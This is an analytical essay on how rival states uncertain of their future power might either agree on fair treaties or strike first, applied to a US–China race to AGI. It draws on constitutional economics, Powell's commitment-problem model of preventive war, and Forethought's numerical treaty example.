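# Uncertainty About Future Rank: When Rivals Seize Power Early Instead of Agreeing on Fair Rules

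## Two responses to not knowing who will end up ahead

Large political and technological changes can reorder who is strong and who is weak. Before such a change, the parties may not know their future rank, meaning how much power they will hold relative to their rivals once the transition is over. Theorists disagree about how self-interested actors respond to this uncertainty. One school, which grew out of the economics of constitutions, holds that people who cannot tell whether they will be strong or weak have a selfish reason to agree on rules that treat both decently. Scholars of war have more often worried that rivals who fear ending up weak will attack, race or entrench themselves while they still can.

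Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which both responses are possible. The United States and China each expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, to make one of them dominant, and each puts its own chance of winning at one half. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner will control 10,000 and the loser will control 1. While neither knows who will win, they can sign a treaty that gives each 5,000 units regardless of the outcome.

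The gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average, almost the same as the treaty offers, so a state that cared only about averages would have no reason to sign a treaty. The treaty is attractive because falling from 10 units to 1 hurts more than climbing from 5,000 to 10,000 helps. This is the insurance motive, the wish to protect oneself against ending up weak by agreeing now to share or limit power. The motive disappears once a state knows it has won, just as, in Forethought's comparison, nobody can insure a house that lightning has already struck.

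The other option is seizure, which means using power now to lock in one's position before the outcome is settled or a lead slips away. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that a country with an overwhelming lead could break any treaty it had signed on the way up, and nobody could stop it. Its rivals' sovereignty would depend on its goodwill, so they may have a self-interested case for going to war first.

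The real governments have so far talked a little but mostly competed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after a summit in September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but says it is unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that President Trump also said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The channel may well prevent an accident, but it does not determine how the 10,000 units are divided.

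### Real ignorance and imagined ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls linked ignorance to fairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, he asks readers to imagine free and equal persons who must agree on principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides everything about their personal characteristics and their social and historical circumstances. The veil is a hypothetical device for thinking impartially.

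The economist James Buchanan, who wrote *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) with Gordon Tullock, wanted a version of the veil of ignorance that actual people could experience. The philosopher Loren Lomasky explains the idea in Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan as Political Philosopher*. A rule adopted today will govern an indefinite number of later decisions, and each person will come to those decisions in many different roles, sometimes advantaged and sometimes not. Prudence alone then favours institutions that serve a person tolerably well in every role. This veil of uncertainty is real ignorance of one's own future position, and it gives self-interested people a reason to choose rules that treat every position fairly.

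Lomasky likes the idea but doubts that people are usually uncertain enough about their future position for it to work. His example is the cost of pensions and Medicare. People know which generation they belong to, so they can work out roughly what they would gain or lose from a new rule, and they go back to ordinary bargaining.

Rawls's imaginary parties can only choose principles, but real rivals who do not know their future rank can also use budgets, laboratories and weapons to improve their odds. The AI case also lacks the repetition that Buchanan relied on. A voter may lose this year and win the next under the same constitution, but a contest for lasting dominance happens only once, so the loser has no later chance to win. Uncertainty about the outcome may still make a fair division attractive beforehand.

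### What the winner could do afterwards

How frightening it is not to know who will end up ahead depends on what the winner gains. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes across every lever of power and to hold that position indefinitely. The duration matters as much as the power, since a rival that expects to catch up in a few years has a reason to wait.

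Patell and Guest are far from sure that AI could deliver such an advantage. The leader would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to below a disastrous level, which is technically demanding. Delaney finds this more plausible, and thinks that a country that alone developed artificial superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, would more likely than not gain the advantage. A sufficiently alarmed rival government may act before the question is settled, against a threat that later turns out to have been impossible.

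Most changes in relative strength are far smaller than this. The political scientist Jack Levy points out that a power shift, meaning any change over time in what each side could win by force, can cause trouble well before one side overtakes the other. In *Preventive War*, he argues that a limited shift is most dangerous when the rising side is about to cross a military threshold. Acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example, because stronger neighbours lose much of their leverage over a small state once it has a bomb.

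Power shifts undermine agreements through what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains this with a rising state and a declining state. Both would prefer a promise that the rising state will not exploit its coming strength to a costly war. But both can see that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is stronger, so the declining state may decide to fight while it can. This can happen even when neither side is lying or badly informed. Robert Powell's formal condition specifies how large and fast the shift must be before the bargain collapses.

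Kocher's two states know which of them is rising. Neither the United States nor China knows this, so a treaty between them has to bind whichever side turns out to have won. Forethought, which favours early deals, admits that a party that grows confident of taking most of the resources has a strong selfish reason to defect, and that lost reputation or sanctions would do little to deter a power beyond everyone's reach. A wider gap between the winner's 10,000 and the loser's 1 makes both sides want insurance more beforehand, but it also gives the winner less reason to honour the deal afterwards.

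### Preventive and preemptive attack

If rivals do fight, it matters which fear led them to attack. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Levy sums up its logic as "better now than later". In a preemptive attack, the attacker thinks that the rival is about to strike and that moving first is an advantage.

Levy also distinguishes preemption from prevention by what the attacker wants. States that preempt feel forced into a war they do not want, while states that act preventively want a war soon because they expect a worse one later. A state acting preventively need not fire the first shot, so the order of events in a crisis is a poor guide to motive. On Levy's reading, German leaders in 1914 wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Germany would not be blamed.

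Writers on AI use "preemptive" and "preventive" loosely. Delaney calls a war to keep an adversary from superintelligence "pre-emptive", and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) writes of "military preemption" to ensure that no one can build such a system. By Levy's distinction both would be preventive, since the target may have no plan to attack anybody. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Forces that can survive a surprise attack greatly reduce the temptation to preempt, but they do less to reassure a government that expects them to be obsolete in ten years. Preemptive fear is also typical of the security dilemma, in which what one side does to be safe makes the other less safe, even if neither wants to dominate.

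### Attacking, racing and entrenching

War is the most violent form of seizure, but probably not the most likely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to others. An attacker improves its rank by weakening its rival. Sabotage belongs in the same category, because a state that wrecks a competitor's data centre is also trying to set that competitor back. Levy, however, reserves "preventive war" for open military force and lists covert action among the alternatives to it.

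A state that races builds up its own assets and leaves its rival's alone. According to CNAS, the belief that whoever reaches AGI first may gain a permanent advantage has led to calls for both racing, through an AGI "Manhattan Project," and military action. Racing is much easier to begin because it need not violate any treaty, a government can present it as industrial policy, and no one has to decide in advance who the enemy is. But Patell and Guest note in passing that governments trying to keep pace may develop and deploy AI recklessly.

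In entrenchment, a rival that is already ahead uses an advantage that might fade to secure a lasting one, for instance by locking competitors out of a supply chain or, in domestic politics, by rewriting the election rules before the next vote. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary first-mover gains in AGI from gains that reinforce themselves. If small leads compound, as Patell and Guest think they may, the leader could become entrenched without ever making a dramatic decision to do so, and its rivals would have just as much reason for alarm.

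Evidence about one of these forms of seizure does not transfer easily to the others. A long record of states declining to bomb a rising rival would be reassuring about war but would be almost no evidence about racing. The forms also differ in how far they rule out agreement. Washington and Beijing can race while sharing what they learn about testing models, but it is hard to imagine them doing so while one bombs the other's laboratories.

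### What exactly the rivals do not know

In this debate, "uncertainty" can refer to at least three things rivals may not know: who will lead, what the other side is doing now, and what it would do if it won.

Not knowing who will lead is the only kind of ignorance that places anyone behind a veil of uncertainty. This ignorance includes doubt about whether any power will become dominant. Patell and Guest observe that America's adversaries may be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible and, if it is, whether the United States is on course for one.

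Not knowing what a rival is doing now is different from not knowing who will end up stronger. Kocher, drawing on work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, gives the 2003 Iraq war as his example of the first. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapons programme. The doubt was about what was going on inside Iraq, not about whether Iraq would end up the stronger country.

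An adversary also may not know whether the United States would use a decisive advantage to "trample" it, Patell and Guest's word for threatening a country's survival. Even if American officials were completely candid about their present intentions, this uncertainty would remain, because officials leave office, and those who stay may come to want different things once dominance is within reach.

These kinds of ignorance can occur separately. Two states could fully inspect each other's laboratories and still not know whose approach will work. That seems a promising setting for a treaty, because little is uncertain except their ranks. But a state that is sure it is losing and doesn't know how the winner will behave has little to offer in exchange for insurance and may have much to gain from striking. Uncertainty may therefore encourage agreement or cause war, depending on what is unknown.

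There are historical examples of both responses. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, whose signatories provided for a review after 30 years, partly because they did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Their uncertainty was more about the value of those resources than about their own rank. Levy's examples of states that attacked include Japan against the United States in 1941 and Israel against an Iraqi reactor in 1981. He also names states that saw a rival rising and did not attack: Britain as the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States while first the Soviet Union and then China acquired nuclear weapons.

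Cases like Japan in 1941 need careful reading, because its leaders expected their country to decline and did not see the odds as even. Every serious participant in the dispute can accept that rivals sometimes share power and sometimes seize it. They disagree about the conditions: how long a winner could stay on top, whether any promise would bind the winner, whether an attack now would succeed, and how much each side can see of what the other is doing.

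## The case for fair rules: uncertainty as a reason to insure

The argument that uncertainty leads to fair rules holds even if everyone is selfish. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) imagine a selfish person choosing how a group will make its later decisions. If a few members can decide for everyone, decisions come quickly, but many will go against him. If every decision needs unanimous consent, he can block any that would harm him, but the haggling may never end, because each member can hold out for the whole benefit. He wants the rule that minimizes the harm and the haggling combined. Because he cannot tell which side he will be on in later votes, he may himself suffer any harm the rule does to losers.

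### Why general and lasting rules blur self-interest

Buchanan and Tullock argue that it is difficult to rig the rules in one's own favour. A person who wants a partisan rule must foresee which issues will come up, see that the best general rule would go against him on some of them, and know of another rule that would serve him better there. They grant that people can often do this much. But he must also gain more on those issues than he loses under the partisan rule on all the others, which he would need to be close to omniscient to work out, and everyone else must agree to the rule.

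Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, add that people's uncertainty depends partly on what they are choosing. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in milk price supports because he can see what it would cost him. He might still back a rule that ended political interference with all prices. He would lose his own support but stop paying for other people's, and the net effect on his wealth is hard to calculate. His interest is also harder to judge when a rule will last for decades, since nobody can forecast their own position that far ahead, or when there is a delay between adopting the rule and applying it. Whoever drafts a rule can therefore increase people's uncertainty about how it will affect them by making the rule broader, longer-lasting or later to take effect.

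Brennan and Buchanan also describe a lottery that selfish people would refuse. One citizen, drawn at random, would decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everybody has the same chance of becoming this dictator, but almost everyone would refuse because the potential losses far outweigh what the dictator could expect to gain. A race between two powers for a decisive strategic advantage resembles this lottery, but the odds of winning are much better and the stakes are much higher.

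Neither book claims that such agreement is always possible. Buchanan and Tullock write that a dominant group, sure of its position, would never, on economic grounds, adopt rules that gave weaker groups an equal say. People who start out unequal can still agree, but only if they have some prospect of changing places.

Brennan and Buchanan use land reform to illustrate a subtler obstacle. Suppose everyone agrees that breaking up large estates would raise national output by more than enough to compensate the owners. The landless may still refuse to pay if they think they could soon control a government that would confiscate the land, and owners who trust their own political influence may ask for too much. Brennan and Buchanan mention slavery in the American South of the 1850s as another example, and warn that revolution or civil war may take the place of reform in such settings. Rivals approaching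 AGI don't know how a rule will affect them, which makes agreement easier, but they also don't know who could take what they want without an agreement, which can prevent one.

### An equal chance of every position

The economist John Harsanyi took the idea to its limit. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, asks what society a rational person would choose if they had the same chance, 1/n, of ending up as each of its n members. He assumes that this person maximises expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value weighted by its probability, and so picks the society with the highest average utility. Harsanyi meant this as a model of moral judgement for people who usually know their own place and try to disregard it. Rivals just before an intelligence explosion, a period of sharply accelerating AI progress, would know less about their future place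 and so have less to disregard, although Forethought concedes that their veil of ignorance is only partial.

Rawls thought that people behind a veil would instead judge each society by the position of its worst-off member. Harsanyi replied that nobody could live by that rule. It would forbid a New Yorker from taking a wonderful job in Chicago if they had to fly there, because the plane might crash.

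The dispute bears on how strong the insurance motive is. A rival that looked only at the worst case would accept almost any treaty, because even one that gives it 2 units is better than the 1 unit it gets by losing the race. Under Harsanyi's reasoning, a rival would accept a treaty without being that cautious, as long as a large loss hurts it more than an equal gain helps.

### Courts as political insurance

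Politicians who write constitutions are not behind a complete veil either, since they usually have some idea of how popular they are. According to the insurance theory of courts, their fear of losing office gives them a reason to limit power. *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (Ginsburg 2002) builds on a 1994 argument by the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer. He argued that politicians prefer independent courts when they expect elections to continue and expect to lose them, but prefer judges they can control when they expect to keep winning.

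Ginsburg states the theory as an inequality. Drafters will create courts with the power to strike down laws if the probability of losing office, multiplied by the average harm from losing it, exceeds the harm from having judges who may not do what the drafters want. This insurance is fairly cheap, because a constitutional court needs only a few judges and costs much less to run than a second legislative chamber. The theory implies that courts will be weaker where one party dominates, which researchers have since tested. Ginsburg reasons that if courts were mainly a way to make promises credible, they should instead be stronger there, because small parties have most to fear from a dominant one and will demand stronger guarantees before they sign.

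Ginsburg also mentions a side effect that insurers call moral hazard. A party protected by the courts may campaign less hard, because it would lose less if defeated. Insurers usually see this as a problem, but if two states are racing to build a dangerous technology, getting them to race less hard might be the greatest benefit of insuring them against defeat.

### A treaty between two rivals

The Forethought example of the United States and China illustrates this reasoning with numbers. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, while a treaty can divide 10,000 between the two. Forethought assumes that each government values every tenfold increase equally, and sets the utility of r units at log₁₀(r). One unit therefore has a utility of 0, 100 units have a utility of 2, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4.

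A state with probability p of winning then has an expected utility of 4p. Its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it would accept in place of the gamble, is 10^(4p) units. At even odds this is 10², or 100 units. The two states together need only 200 units to prefer a treaty, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over. The surplus falls as the odds become more lopsided:

| Chance of winning for the side ahead | Least it would accept | Least its rival would accept | Surplus |
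|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (neither ahead) | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which have a utility of about 3.7. The side ahead prefers this to the gamble as long as 4p is below 3.7, so an even split suits both sides when each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range they can still make a deal, but a state with a 99% chance will insist on at least 91% of everything. This softens Buchanan and Tullock's warning about dominant groups, because on these assumptions a dominant state would refuse an even split but would still give up a little for certainty.

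At even odds, any division that gives each side at least 1% is better for both than the gamble. The insurance motive therefore explains why they would sign a treaty, but not why its terms would be fair. The general rules that constitutional economists insist on can explain this. Suppose the treaty may not name either country and can only specify what the winner keeps. If the winner keeps 9,900 units and the loser gets 100, the treaty is worth 995 units to each side beforehand. If the winner must share equally, it is worth 5,000. Each side therefore wants the equal rule out of self-interest, and that rule also has the highest average utility.

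When the odds are unequal, leaving the names out of a rule is no longer enough to make both sides want the same one. A state with an 80% chance of winning would most like a rule that lets the winner keep 80%, while its rival would most like the winner to keep 20%. They have to bargain as usual, much like Lomasky's voters who know which generation they belong to.

### Why waiting shrinks the gain

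Forethought argues that the two states should sign as early as possible, whatever the current odds. It reasons that if both sides forecast rationally and agree that the United States has an 80% chance today, they cannot expect that figure to rise tomorrow, because they would already have raised it. News may move the odds in either direction, but the average change is zero.

The surplus can shrink over time. Suppose the odds are even today, and a technical breakthrough next year will give one side or the other a 90% chance. The surplus will fall from 9,800 today to 6,016 next year, whichever side makes the breakthrough.

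The same thing happens when one side is already ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance, and next year's news is equally likely to move this to 70% or 90%. A move to 70% would raise the surplus by 944, from 8,409 to 9,353, but a move to 90% would cut it by 2,393, to 6,016. The average surplus therefore falls to 7,685. Forethought proves the general case from the shape of the surplus curve, which bends downwards everywhere, so a move away from even odds always reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them raises it.

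The side that is ahead still has a reason to hold out. The least it will accept rises steeply as its chances improve, from 631 units at 70% to 1,585 at 80% and 3,981 at 90%, so good news strengthens its bargaining position more than bad news weakens it. Suppose each side always gets its minimum plus half of what remains. The United States would get 5,789 units by signing today and an average of 6,148 by waiting for the news. Waiting would reduce China's average from 4,211 to 3,852.

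Forethought answers that the weaker side can compensate the stronger one for signing now. In this example, because the United States dislikes risk, it values waiting at about 6,091 guaranteed units, and China values waiting at about 3,759. These total 9,850, so an immediate deal dividing all 10,000 units can make both better off, but only by about 150 units combined. If both sides are confident of signing eventually, they lose little by waiting. They lose much more if they never sign, and that becomes more likely each time a leader holding out for better terms receives good news.

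A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post AGI outcomes*, an online summary of the paper, doubts that these deals must be made early or not at all. The reader suggests that some agents might not need a treaty. After winning, they could reflect, conclude that they would have agreed to share, and compensate the loser anyway, like an insurer that pays people whose houses burned down before they had bought a policy. But as the reader admits, nobody can guarantee that all agents will be able to do this in time, so a government deciding today would be reckless to rely on it.

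### How much depends on the assumptions

Forethought assumes that both sides agree on the odds. A treaty can still be possible if they don't, even though real governments may each think they are winning. With logarithmic utility, if each believes it has a 90% chance, each will demand at least 3,981 units, and 10,000 units are enough to satisfy both. Both will accept an even split as long as neither puts its own chance above about 92%.

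Milder risk aversion leaves much less room for such optimism. A simpler example from Forethought measures utility as the square root of resources. In the race between the United States and China, that makes the gamble worth 2,550 units at even odds, and either side would reject an even split if it put its own chance of winning above about 70%. Disagreement also weakens the argument for signing early, because a government that thinks the evidence will soon prove it right will want to wait for the odds to shift in its favor.

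The figure of 5,000 units also depends on the winner honoring the treaty. Suppose each side thinks there is only a 10% chance of that, and that a broken treaty would leave both with the original even gamble. The treaty is then worth 148 units to each side, compared with 100 without it. At a 50% chance, it is worth 707. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of monitoring, mutual retaliation and AI-run enforcement could make a treaty hold.

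A doubtful promise is better than none if signing it has no downside. But a state that slows its own programme to comply may lose a great deal if its rival cheats. If it gives the treaty a 10% chance of holding, it should refuse to sign if complying would lower its chance of winning from 50% to below about 45%. More trust can justify much more restraint. If the state gave the treaty a 50% chance of holding, it could accept a fall in its own chance of winning to about 8%.

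The model also leaves out seizure. The two governments can sign a treaty or race, but neither can change the odds through bombing, sabotage or other means. Suppose that a strike would raise one side's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and ignore the damage it would do. The gamble would be worth 631 units to the attacker, far less than the 5,000 it would get from a treaty it fully trusted. To beat that treaty, a strike would have to raise the attacker's chance of winning above 92%. But the attacker would easily prefer the 70% gamble to a treaty with a 10% chance of holding, and would sign only if it thought that chance was at least about 47%. For states with these preferences, the temptation to strike comes mostly from doubt that the treaty will hold.

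States that are far behind are also tempted to stop the race altogether. If a state has less than a 25% chance of winning, the gamble is worth less to it than the 10 units it holds today, so it gains from the transition only if it can get a credible treaty.

Most of the surplus comes from the states' aversion to risk. If they valued every unit equally, sharing would bring no gain. Each state's even gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, so the two together would be worth 10,001. That is one more than the treaty can divide, because the loser of the race keeps its single unit.

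If the odds were unequal, the side less likely to win would still want a treaty. A state with a one-in-four chance would value its gamble at about 2,501 units and would accept half. Its rival would value its gamble at about 7,500 and refuse. Ginsburg argues similarly that a party more likely than not to lose office has reason to want strong courts even if it does not mind risk. That explains why the likely loser wants insurance, but without risk aversion the likely winner has no reason to provide it.

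Governments may not value resources the way Forethought supposes. Harsanyi stressed that such utility functions measure how much people want things, not just their taste for gambling. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must want the $1,000 very badly. A government that mainly wants security and prosperity for its people will find each additional unit of resources less useful than the last, which fits logarithmic utility reasonably well. A government that wants to spread its ideology as far as possible may value the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first. One that wants supremacy for its own sake has even less reason to share, because half the resources would give it less than half of what it wants.

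If the contest itself destroyed resources, even these governments could gain from a deal, provided they cared about how much they ended up with. Suppose fighting or racing destroyed a tenth of the winner's 10,000 units. Each risk-neutral state would then value an even gamble at 4,500.5 units, and a treaty would save 999 units between them. This saving doesn't come from insurance, because it would be just as large if both sides already knew who would win.

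## The case for striking first: power that is about to shift

States have fought ruinous wars over disputes even when both sides would have gained from a peaceful settlement. One of the oldest explanations is that power was about to shift from one side to the other. The political scientist Robert Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, traces this explanation to the Greek historian Thucydides, who thought the real cause of the fifth-century BC war between Athens and Sparta was the growth of Athenian power and Sparta's alarm at it.

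Athens had grown rich on trade and naval power. Sparta still depended on farming, a land army and slave labour, and its rulers feared that reform would set off a slave revolt. On Gilpin's account, the Spartans eventually came to believe that their position would worsen the longer they waited, and from then on they were deciding only when to fight. Some historians think that Athenian power had already peaked by then, but this hardly matters for explaining the outbreak of war, because the Spartans acted on what they believed.

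### Does the rising side attack, or the declining one?

Power-transition theories trace major wars to a rising state catching up with a dominant one. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out the theory in 1958. He argued that the rising state starts the war, and does so before it has caught up, because it wants to speed up its rise and remake an international order that gives it too little.

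Levy traces the later history of this claim in his contribution to DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XII-2*, a set of reviews of a book on whether the United States and China are bound to collide. Organski had relied on a few cases from the 1930s. When he and Jacek Kugler tested the theory on more wars in 1980, they still blamed the rising state but found that it attacked after overtaking its rival. In 2000, Ronald Tammen and others in the same school reported that the risk of war rises before the overtaking and falls after it. Levy considers the timing unresolved.

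He also thinks that Organski's original version has a logical problem. A state that will be stronger in ten years should wait until then, and Organski himself said that attacking sooner would be foolish. The declining state is the one with a reason to hurry. Tammen and colleagues reply that a dominant state would not start a preventive war, because breaking its own rules would unsettle its allies. Levy doubts this, and it is hard to see why allies who like the existing order would object more to a broken rule than to a new power replacing the whole order.

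In *The Origins of Major War*, Dale Copeland argues that dominant states start major wars when they expect a deep decline that they cannot reverse. As Levy summarises another part of the argument, a declining state is more likely to attack when there are only two great powers. When there are several, it has a better chance of finding allies against the rising state, and it has more to fear from bystanders if the war weakens it.

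Gilpin's theory is about the conditions that make a great war likely in an international system. He does not say which side starts such a war, because he thinks nobody can reliably tell. For example, most historians treat an Athenian decree against the city of Megara as the trigger for the war with Sparta, but it could as easily be called Athens's first move in a war that Sparta and its allies had already begun.

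The dispute over whether rising or declining states start wars matters for rivals who do not know their future rank. If rising states start wars out of ambition, a state becomes more likely to attack when it learns it is ahead, but if declining states start them, the greater danger is a state that has just learned it is falling behind.

Many power shifts pass without a war, which power-transition theorists explain by arguing that rising states fight only when they are dissatisfied. They say Britain and the United States avoided war at the end of the nineteenth century because the Americans were content with the order Britain had built. That is plausible, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure satisfaction. They have tried the similarity of two states' alliances and the interest rates at which states can borrow, but both measures have met substantial objections. Without an agreed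 measure, it is too easy to call a rising state satisfied just because it did not fight.

Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, finds no support for power-transition theory or for rationalist theories of war in general. From a data set of wars since 1648, he concludes that rising and dominant powers seldom fought mainly for security or material gain and far more often fought for standing. His result should lower confidence that fear of a power shift explains most wars. But it depends on separating motives that leaders tend to mix, since a government afraid of losing first place may fear for both its safety and its prestige.

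The theory also does not explain why the two states fail to strike a deal. Levy and Jonathan DiCicco made this criticism in an earlier assessment of the research programme, *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (DiCicco and Levy, 1999). Power-transition researchers mostly tested whether power shifts and wars occur together, and had no theory of how the states bargain between the shift and the war.

### Why the bargain fails

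James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* set out a theory of bargaining. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that Fearon's result for preventive war is a special case of a more general one. Neither side in these models is mistaken about anything, and each knows how strong the other is and will become.

In each period, two sides divide a new prize worth 1, such as a year's income from a territory. If they fight, the winner takes every prize from then on, the loser gets nothing, and the war permanently destroys part of each prize.

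| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | The rising side's chance of winning a war now | 0.3 |
| Δ | The amount by which that chance will rise next period | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| d | The share of the prize that war destroys | 0.2 |
| δ | The discount factor, or what one unit next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| B | The value today of all the prizes together, 1/(1 − δ) | 10 |
| M₁(t) | What the rising side can secure by fighting in period t | 2.4 now |
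| M₂(t) | What the declining side can secure by fighting in period t | 5.6 now |

The declining side has a 70% chance of winning a war today. If it wins, it will hold 80% of a stream of prizes worth 10, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10, or 5.6.

Suppose the declining side holds off, and the rising side's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.8. The declining side can get at most the entire prize today, worth 1. From next period on, it must leave the rising side at least what that side could expect from fighting, which is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64 of each prize, so it keeps at most 0.36. Those later shares are worth a total of 3.24 today, so peace is worth at most 4.24. The declining side attacks because it expects more than that from fighting now.

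The war leaves the two sides with 8 units between them instead of 10. Both would do better under a deal that gave the declining side 6.5 and the rising side 3.5. But they face the commitment problem that Kocher describes, because next period the rising side will be able to take shares worth 5.76 in today's terms, and nothing can hold it to 3.5.

If the rising side's chance will only go from 0.3 to 0.4, it can demand just 0.32 of each later prize. The declining side can then get as much as 7.12 from peace, which leaves plenty of room for a deal.

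Powell's general condition comes from the same reasoning. The most that the rising side can credibly offer is everything except what it will soon be able to take by force, or B − δM₁(t+1). The declining side fights if M₂(t) is larger than this. Subtracting M₁(t) from both sides and rearranging gives:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the power shift, which is how much more the rising rival will be able to secure by force next period than it can now. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total loss the two rivals would avoid by not fighting. War follows when the shift in a single period is larger than the surplus. In the example, the surplus is 2, the part of the prize that war would destroy. The large shift is 3.36 and the small one is 0.48.

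With these numbers, the declining side fights if its rival's chance of winning will rise by more than about 0.31. It accepts larger shifts when war is more destructive. If war destroyed 30% of the prize, the declining side would accept even the large shift without fighting.

The condition also bears on the dispute about timing. When both sides care almost as much about the future as the present, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, which does not depend on the starting balance of power. A state whose chance of winning rises from 10% to 40% then endangers peace as much as one whose chance rises from 35% to 65%. The moment of overtaking, which power-transition theorists have spent decades trying to locate, therefore has no special importance. The declining side is always the one that strikes, so when a rising state attacks early, as in Organski's version, something else must explain it, perhaps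 resentment or a wish to impress allies.

Governments do not know p or Δ, and much of what Levy lists as strengthening or weakening the preventive motive concerns how they estimate them. Britain appeased Germany in the mid-1930s largely because its leaders expected Germany's military advantage to be temporary. Japan went to war in 1904 fearing that Russian strength would jump once the Trans-Siberian railway was complete. German generals in 1914 were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but thought that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together.

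The discount factor is harder to estimate. Elected leaders face the consequences of a war they start now, while their successors face the consequences of a decline they allow, which should make them less willing to fight for the future. But Levy cites psychological research showing that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits that pattern. Copeland attributes it to Japanese leaders' fear of decline as trade restrictions cut their country off from resources. Japan was already the weaker side and had poor odds, so it had less to gain from fighting than the declining state in the example, but its leaders still preferred those odds to the future they expected if they did not fight.

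### Coups, entrenched policies and slow decline

Powell's condition applies to any two parties, with or without armies, when they share a stream of benefits, neither can bind itself for the future, each can use some form of power to lock in a share at some loss, and the share each could lock in changes over time. In a coup, for example, an elite that still controls the army faces a majority that is about to gain power. The majority would promise to leave the elite's wealth alone in return for a peaceful transition. But once the majority governs, it can tax as it likes, so the elite may seize power while it still controls the army.

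A party that expects to lose the next election faces the same problem in milder form. Its opponents cannot commit to keeping its programmes, because one Congress cannot bind another. The party may therefore shield an agency from political control, even if that makes the agency work worse, or run up public debt so that its successors have less to spend on things it dislikes. Both are seizure by entrenchment, and both waste resources that the parties could have shared if they had been able to make binding promises.

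The politicians Ginsburg describes also fear losing office, and they respond by creating courts that will protect whoever loses. Insulating an agency, by contrast, protects only the current officeholders' policy. A party can often insulate an agency without its rivals' consent, which may be why doing so is tempting even when a general rule would serve everyone better.

A shift of power within a state can also cause a war with another state. Suppose that a state could get 68% of a disputed territory by negotiating, while a war is worth 48% to it on average, so it should negotiate. But suppose that the faction in office keeps nine-tenths of the state's gains while it governs, and one-tenth if it loses office. If it settles, it has a 30% chance of staying in power. If it fights and wins, it has an 80% chance. By Powell's formula, the settlement is then worth 0.23 to the faction and the war 0.36.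 The faction takes the country to war because its domestic rivals cannot promise to compensate it for making peace.

Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) shows that slow shifts can also cause war if they go on for long enough, because a declining state considers everything it will eventually lose, not just what it will lose next year. Powell's models compare one period with the next, which makes it look as though only sudden shifts are dangerous.

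A variation on the earlier example shows how. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning starts at 0.3 and grows by 0.05 a year for ten years, and both sides value next year at 99% of this year. All the prizes together are now worth 100, and the declining side can secure 56 by fighting at once. Next year the rising side will be able to secure shares worth about 28 today. The two claims total 84, which is less than the 100 available, and the same test gives nearly the same answer in every later year. But after six years the rising side will be able to secure shares worth 45 today, which brings the total to 101. No division of the prize can satisfy both claims, so the two sides cannot keep the peace for six years, even though no single year's change is large enough to cause a war.

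This result requires both sides to be patient. If they valued next year only 90% as much as this year, as in the original example, a deal would remain possible throughout the same ten-year rise. Governments that think in decades can therefore find it harder to reach a deal during a slow shift in power than governments that think only as far as the next election.

Powell describes another route to war, one that doesn't require a shift in power. In most models, peace costs nothing, but deterring an attack costs money every year. Suppose a state receives half of every prize, has an even chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of what is at stake, and would no longer need to arm after winning. It will prefer to fight once deterrence takes more than a fifth of its income. President Eisenhower expressed a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his Secretary of State that the cost of deterring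 the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States kept paying for deterrence and did not attack, so either the cost was bearable or war looked far worse.

### Adding a strike to the treaty example

In Powell's account, the declining side knows it is declining. In Forethought's example, neither the United States nor China can expect its position to get worse on average. This removes the simplest reason for a preventive attack, but an attack may still be tempting if it can improve the attacker's odds.

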